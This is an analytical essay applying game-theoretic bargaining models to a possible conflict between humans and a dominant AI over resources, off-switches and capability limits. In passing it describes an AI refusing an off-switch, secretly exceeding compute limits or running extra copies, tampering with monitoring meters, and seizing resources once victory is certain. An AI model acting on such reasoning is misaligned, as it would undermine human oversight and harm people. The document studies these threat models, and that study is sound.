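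Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But we can infer little from these results about a party that could seize everything it now buys. Salib and Goldstein mention a closer case in a footnote. In Portugal, inquisitors targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Many merchants disappeared and foreign traders became reluctant to do business there, but the damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition.

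*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes the payoffs in the attack-or-ignore game to reflect how much each side depends on the other. With moderate dependence, the AI manages supply chains and energy grids while humans run the power stations and data centres. With deep dependence, the AI also relies on human labour to maintain and expand its infrastructure. The table gives the AI's payoffs. It also compares the two sides' combined payoff from peace with the sum of what each could get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

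| Dependence | AI's payoff in peace | AI's payoff from attacking peaceful humans | Both sides' payoffs in peace | Sum of what each could get by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | 3,500 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Deep | 4,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

With moderate dependence, the AI still gains by attacking, so both sides attack in the draft's version of the game. A transfer of 500 from humans to the AI could be just enough to prevent this. In peace, the AI would then have 4,000 and humans 3,000, and neither could do better by a surprise attack. With deep dependence, both sides prefer peace even without a transfer, provided each expects the other to keep the peace.

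The payoffs are assumptions, but they show why it is useful to track how much an AI depends on humans. An AI that could build and repair its own data centres would have less to lose from war. Its dependence on humans could fall even while trade between them was growing.

### When victory is certain

In the limit case, the AI's chance of winning is 1 and each side's cost of fighting stays at 0.1, so the war payoffs are 0.9 for the AI and −0.1 for humans. Under the threat-point formula, the AI's share is 1 + (0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 1, so humans get nothing, regardless of what they held before.

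In the war-option model, humans have to offer a dissatisfied AI only its war payoff of 0.9. If humans held 0.7, they keep 0.1. If they held 0.05, the AI already has 0.95 and would get less by fighting, so humans keep their 0.05.

| Humans' current share | Humans' share, threat point | Humans' share, war option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

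When the AI is certain to win, the boundary survives if the AI's losses from breaching it would at least equal what humans hold. Otherwise, under Powell's rules, humans keep a share equal to the AI's losses from fighting. If the AI could make a final offer, humans might keep nothing, because they would rather surrender everything than fight and lose a further 0.1.

An AI that could wipe out humanity with little loss to itself would have no reason to leave humans a share, however much they would lose in a war.

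In a war, the AI would also lose its half of any gains from trade that the war destroyed. If humans hold 0.7, that half would have to be worth 0.6 for the boundary to hold, since the AI loses only 0.1 from the fighting itself. The total gains would then be 1.2, more than the value of the resource. If humans held only 0.2, total gains of 0.2 would be enough.

The comparison also depends on how much the AI values what the humans hold. If it would gain only 0.08 from taking the humans' 0.7, a loss of 0.1 would be enough to deter it. The boundary is therefore safest around things that humans value much more than the AI does, such as their bodies or a modest amount of farmland, as long as the AI has no strong use for the same matter or energy.

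### The best case for each disagreement point

The threat point fits best when the AI faces imminent shutdown. If talks fail, it loses everything, so it has no status quo to return to. If humans also expect it to strike before they can turn it off, they have a reason to hurry. An impasse is then likely to end in a fight, even if both sides would prefer to keep talking. By contrast, an AI with secure property and no fear of deletion could let the talks drag on.

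The strongest argument for the status quo point assumes that there are many AIs. A dominant AI might prefer existing law because the same law protects its property from other AIs, and seizing what humans hold could weaken that protection.

Suppose an AI that holds 0.3 of a resource could seize the humans' 0.7 with certainty at a cost of 0.1, but would then run a risk r of losing the whole resource to other AIs. Its expected payoff from seizing would be 0.9 − r, so it would leave the humans' share alone if r were at least 0.6. If it held 0.8 and seizure cost the same, a risk of 0.1 would be enough. Fear of other AIs could therefore protect a small human holding much more easily than a large one.

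This protection would fail if the AIs could agree on rules that covered only themselves. Goldstein's account of AI police forces suggests how they might enforce such rules without human help. The protection would also fail if only one AI had enough power to matter, since it would have no other AIs to fear. Salib and Goldstein think this might happen because the first system with broadly human abilities could crowd out investment in rivals.

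AIs might still hesitate to exclude humans if the weaker AIs thought they could be excluded next. They might also value what humans produce when their ownership is secure. Salib and Goldstein note that United States courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. Such taxes would destroy the benefits of trading with them. The comparison is encouraging only if humans remain useful and the AIs cannot easily predict which AIs would lose from a change in the rules.

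The war-option model is the better guide when the AI's holdings are secure, neither side fears a surprise attack, and the AI could still gain by fighting, because talks can then stall without a war. Critch's tests for what protects each party's holdings help identify such cases.

None of these disagreement points determines the outcome if the AI can take what it wants without bargaining. An AI that is certain to win can expect humans to give way, because fighting would only add to their losses. The AI's loss of 0.1, which protected humans in the war-option model, may then disappear, since it occurs only if they fight. Such a loss protects the boundary only if the seizure itself causes it, for example by damaging machinery the AI needs or triggering an automatic system that destroys its chips.

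Bargaining could resume after the seizure if humans had something the AI could not take, such as knowledge they could withhold or work they could deliberately do badly. If willing cooperation were worth 0.2 to the two sides together and the AI now held the whole resource, an equal split of the gains would give humans 0.1, regardless of how much they held before the seizure.

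## Checking whether a settlement would last as power shifts

A boundary that passes the survival test now can fail it later if power shifts. Suppose the AI holds 0.3 of the resource and has a 0.2 chance of winning a fight. Its war payoff is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it has no reason to attack. Humans have no reason to attack either, because their war payoff is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which they already hold. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 0.9, its war payoff becomes 0.8. Because this exceeds its 0.3 share, the AI is then dissatisfied and can reopen the deal, whatever it promised when it was weak.

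### The commitment problem

Humans who expect this may prefer to fight while they are still strong. Powell analyses such cases in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two sides may fight even if they agree about the odds and costs of war and both prefer some peaceful division, because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break the agreement. Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power is the common mechanism behind several causes of war that scholars had treated separately, including preventive attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

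In a two-period example, the resource is worth 1 in each period. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. The winner of a war in the first period controls the resource in both periods, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

If humans fight at once, they can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 in total. If they wait, the AI will accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second period, which leaves humans at most 0.2. Even if the AI gave them the whole resource in the first period, they would get only 1.2 in total, so every peaceful deal gives them less than they expect from fighting at once.

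The war still destroys 0.4 of a possible 2, and it is worth only 0.2 to the AI. Both sides would be better off if humans got 1.5 in total and the AI got 0.5. But humans would then need to get at least 0.5 of that in the second period, when the AI could get more by fighting than by keeping its word.

A smaller shift makes peace possible again.

| AI's later chance of winning | Least the AI will accept later | Most humans can get by waiting | Does the 0.3 boundary hold later? |
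|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | No |

Humans have a reason to attack first only if the AI's chance of winning will exceed 0.7. If that chance will rise to 0.6, humans can expect a share of 0.5 in the second period and need at least 0.9 in the first. The AI would have to cut its own first-period share from 0.3 to 0.1 or less, in effect compensating humans in advance for letting it grow.

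This remedy is weaker when the future is long, because one period of generosity is then a small part of the total payoff. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, prove that if the parties are patient enough, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace through a shift in power from one period to the next. The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the resource is worth 1 every year forever, a war costs each side 0.1 every year, and both sides have an annual discount factor of 0.95. Fighting now is worth an average of 0.7 a year to humans. Suppose they instead kept the whole resource until the AI's chance of winning reached 0.9, and got 0.2 a year after that. They would do as well as by fighting only if the AI took about 20 years or more to reach that point. If it took five years, they would average 0.38 a year.

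The AI could face the same problem in reverse. Baliga and Sjöström describe rebels who may refuse generous terms from a weakened government because they expect it to go back on the deal once it recovers. An AI that had found a security flaw would be in the rebels' position if it expected engineers to fix the flaw within weeks.

### When the resource is itself a source of power

In the two-period example, the AI's power rose by itself, but a settlement can also shift power, because land, energy and computing hardware help their owner to fight. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this case. In each period, one side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on the shares each side held in the previous period, so each agreement sets the threat point for the next period.

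Fearon shows that if the odds of winning a fight change smoothly with the shares, the weaker side does not fight at the start, even though it knows that every concession will lead to another. The stronger side can always find a demand small enough that accepting it is no worse for the weaker side than fighting. Each concession makes the stronger side slightly stronger, and it then demands another. Schelling called this approach "salami tactics".

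In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resource. Suppose the AI makes the demands, the discount factor is 0.9 and a war would impose a one-time loss of 0.1 on humans. The AI then takes 0.001 of the resource each period. If it starts with 0.3, it will hold the whole resource after 700 periods. If shares had no effect on power, it would take 0.01 immediately and then stop. When concessions weaken humans, they refuse some demands they would otherwise accept, but they lose more in the end.

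How far the boundary moves depends on how sensitive the odds are to the division:

- If an extra 0.1 of the resource raises a side's chance of winning by only 0.05, the division settles near the middle. With the same costs and discount factor, an AI that started with 0.3 would end up with about 0.52.
- If an extra 0.1 raises the chance by 0.2, the side that starts ahead takes almost everything. An AI that held 0.55 would absorb the humans' share, while an AI that held 0.3 would have to give up nearly all of its own.

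Fearon finds that these broad patterns hold under many rules for making offers, as long as either side can fight in any period and each would be dissatisfied with some divisions. The type of resource conceded may matter more than the amount. Conceding farmland would probably do little to raise an AI's chance of winning a fight, so humans could do it without inviting a series of further demands. Conceding chip factories could make further demands much harder to prevent.

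War becomes possible in Fearon's model if a small concession causes a jump in power. His example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. Suppose the AI holds 0.3 of the resource and has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Its expected payoff from war is 0.4, so a further 0.1 of the resource would satisfy it. But if that 0.1 includes a chip factory that would raise its chance of winning to 0.9, it would soon demand 0.8. Patient humans would rather fight now for an expected 0.4 than end up with 0.2. They could avoid the war by offering something of equal value that did not affect the odds, if they had it.

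### Self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a particular danger between humans and AIs for three reasons. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power. They have also sometimes gained abilities suddenly, the kind of jump that causes war in Fearon's model. And AI systems that help to build better AI systems could accelerate progress.

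An agreement that gave an AI the right to improve itself would directly change the balance of power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on this, because allowing limited self-improvement means allowing a limited shift in power. Fearon's result suggests that Goldstein is too pessimistic when improvement is gradual, since humans might accept small steps in return for immediate benefits. Goldstein's worry is more convincing if nobody can tell in advance whether the next step will be small.

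The other agreement would give humans an off-switch. In the running example, the switch that works half the time would also raise the humans' war payoff from 0.1 to 0.5. If the AI had already settled for 0.7, humans would hold only 0.3, so they would become dissatisfied and could demand another 0.2. The AI therefore has reason to refuse the switch unless humans can commit to not making such demands.

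Baliga and Sjöström note a similar difficulty in ending civil wars. Two states can make peace and keep their armies, but a settlement within one country usually requires the rebels to disarm, which shifts power to the government. Gauthier's point about bargains resting on force applies here, since the terms may not last once the rebels give up the weapons that secured them. Humans and AIs that shared power grids and networks would find it hard to keep their forces separate.

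### Encroachments that are hard to see

Salami tactics are harder to resist when the victim cannot measure how much is taken each time. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a claimant who takes some of a resource and a responder who sees only an imperfect signal of how much. The responder can accept the claim or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing.

The claimant would take more if the responder always gave it the benefit of the doubt, but conflict would be certain if the responder never did. In the best equilibrium for both, the claimant takes everything that the responder would not fight to keep, and the responder starts a conflict when the signal is above a certain level. Conflict therefore sometimes happens even though both sides know each other's preferences. If the disputed amount is 1 and the errors in the signal are normally distributed with a standard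 deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a 5% chance of conflict. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 30%.

When the two sides meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on whether the claimant, here the AI, also sees the signal. If it does, humans can set a threshold and respond whenever the signal crosses it. They have a reason to respond, because ignoring a violation would show the AI that they don't enforce the threshold and could lead to lasting conflict. If only humans see the signal, they can ignore a violation without the AI knowing that they noticed it. Wolitzky shows that many kinds of strategy then fail to deter the claimant from taking the whole disputed amount.

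An AI might secretly use more computing power than an agreement allowed, or run extra copies of itself. Wolitzky's result favours using a meter that both sides can read rather than secret surveillance, as long as the AI cannot tamper with the meter. Even a good meter leaves some risk of conflict. In a version of the model where rejecting a claim starts a permanent conflict, the probability that conflict has begun approaches one over time.

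### When each agreement becomes the next status quo

A concession can also weaken a party by setting a precedent. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to demanding at least half. If the demands are incompatible, the players lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division that took effect.

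When today's division affects tomorrow's status quo, both players can end up demanding less. A player who yields once will face a worse status quo from then on, so both have reason to stand firm, and each can expect a demand for everything to end in conflict. Without this effect, a player who committed to anything would demand the whole surplus. Pei shows that when the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which they split the surplus equally in almost every period. These equilibria exist for any initial division that gives both players something.

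Players who started with a division of 0.3 and 0.7 would move to an equal split in such an equilibrium. In the same equilibria, a player who came to hold almost the whole surplus could expect to keep getting that much. Precedent therefore preserves the equal split that the players expect each other to defend, and it can also preserve an extremely unequal one.

In Pei's model, the players are equally strong, neither can eliminate the other, and they lose only one period's surplus in a conflict. Their fallback is the status quo, so the model gives no reason to think that precedent would restrain an AI with a war payoff of 0.8.

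### Focal points

Parties who want to stop at some line still have to agree on which one. Schelling observed that people can often do this without communicating if one option stands out, and he called such an option a focal point. In one of his games, several players silently choose a positive number and win a prize if they all choose the same one, and they tend to choose 1.

He thought that focal points also help to limit wars. If an army stops at the edge of an island, an attack across the water would clearly break the understanding that it will go no further. A line drawn halfway across the island would be less stable, because each further advance would be only a matter of degree. An obvious boundary is therefore useful against salami tactics, in which one side gains ground through a series of small advances.

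Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, and a familiar limit can raise that expectation.

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs lack many of the limits on fighting that human enemies share. Armies may spare each other's civilians partly because each side has civilians to protect, but AIs may not be divided into civilian and military. AIs may also have no cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Without equivalent targets, neither side can easily reciprocate the other's restraint.

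He suggests creating some of the missing symmetry. Humans could give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could centre on its borders. They could also publish a list of penalties for violations, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. For example, the list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

Arguably, the parties already have enough focal points. Schelling's examples include national borders, rivers, shorelines and lines of latitude, and a shoreline is conspicuous no matter who lives behind it. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a future AI would probably know what people mean by a person's skin, a locked door or a national border. It could recognise that humans regard an intrusion into their bodies as a serious violation even if it had no skin itself.

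This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could not find the line, but Goldstein's point about reciprocity remains, because the AI also needs a reason to stop there. A focal point can only select among divisions in the bargaining range. In the running example, the old boundary at 0.3 lies outside that range, so it could not hold however conspicuous it was. If fighting reduced the AI's payoff by 0.5, the range would include 0.3, and an obvious line there could prevent an argument over which division to choose.

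A conspicuous line can also make resistance to a small violation credible. Baliga and Sjöström describe a theory by Gurantz and Hirsch in which everyone expects the defender to resist any challenge, so only a very aggressive opponent would make one. When a challenge comes, the defender concludes that war is likely eventually and prefers to fight before losing more ground. For this to protect a human boundary, humans must still be strong enough to prefer fighting now, and the AI must be unlikely to cross the line by mistake.

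### Enforcement by third parties

An outside enforcer can solve the commitment problem by penalizing any side that reopens a deal. In the two-period example, humans need to get 0.4 in the second period for waiting to be as good for them as fighting. That would leave the AI with 0.6, when it could get 0.8 from a war, so a penalty of 0.2 for attacking would be enough. The AI would also benefit from this penalty, since it would get 0.6 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from an early war.

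Keeping the boundary at 0.3 requires a larger penalty of 0.5, because the AI's payoff from attacking would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Enforcement that strong supports using the status quo as the disagreement point. A weaker enforcer can prevent war, but the division would still be the one the war-option model predicts.

Baliga and Sjöström mention that a third party could also help by lending to the rising party, which could then pay its rival in advance. In the two-period example, the AI could borrow 0.2 in the first period, give it to humans along with its whole current share, and repay the loan out of its later 0.8. But the lender would face the same problem as humans, because a dominant AI might refuse to repay.

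Whoever enforces the settlement has to be independent of both sides and able to hurt the AI after it becomes dominant. Human courts could uphold property and contract rights for AIs, but in a war between humans and AIs they would belong to the human side. Other powerful AIs might enforce the settlement if they had a reason to protect it. Even constitutional protections fail if a group is strong enough to overturn them.

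### Gradual exchange

If nobody can enforce a long agreement, the parties may still be able to make a series of short ones. Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which a side's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, and war costs each side 0.1. If the AI holds a share of 0.1, its chance of winning is 0.54, so it would rather fight for an expected 0.44 than keep what it has. Each concession raises its chance of winning, and it would not be satisfied until it held 0.67. Humans would let it hold at most 0.64 in a single settlement, because fighting at once is worth 0.36 to them, so no single settlement would be acceptable to both sides.

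Smaller transfers can succeed if the AI needs time to turn what it receives into military strength. If the example continues indefinitely, with a cost of 0.1 in every period and a discount factor of 0.9, humans could raise the AI's share from 0.10 to 0.17, then to 0.24 and 0.29, and gradually towards 0.67. At each step, the next transfer is just large enough that the AI does as well by waiting as by attacking. Humans average 0.56 this way, compared with 0.36 from an immediate war.

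Gradual exchange supports the war-option model because the AI's war payoff determines how much it receives. The parties keep their holdings between steps, but the original boundary disappears. The method depends on a delay between receiving a resource and being able to use it in a fight. An AI might need years to turn land into power stations, but it could use a working data centre almost immediately.

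### Limits on growth in capability

Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. In the two-period example, capping the AI's later chance of winning at 0.7 would remove the humans' reason to attack first, but the AI would still be strong enough to demand a larger share later, as in the war-option model. A cap of 0.4 would remove that reason too, and it would keep the AI's war payoff at 0.3, which preserves the boundary and supports the status quo point.

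The AI might accept either limit if the alternative were an attack that left it with an expected 0.2. It would still have a reason to exceed the limit secretly, so the agreement would need monitoring that both sides can see.

A limit on computing power would also need a safety margin, because the same hardware could produce a more capable system than anyone expected. It would have to cover every developer able to build a dominant system. Humans would have to impose it early. When the AI's chance of winning is 0.2, they can credibly threaten to fight to enforce the limit, but at 0.9 their expected gain from fighting would only equal the harm it would do them.
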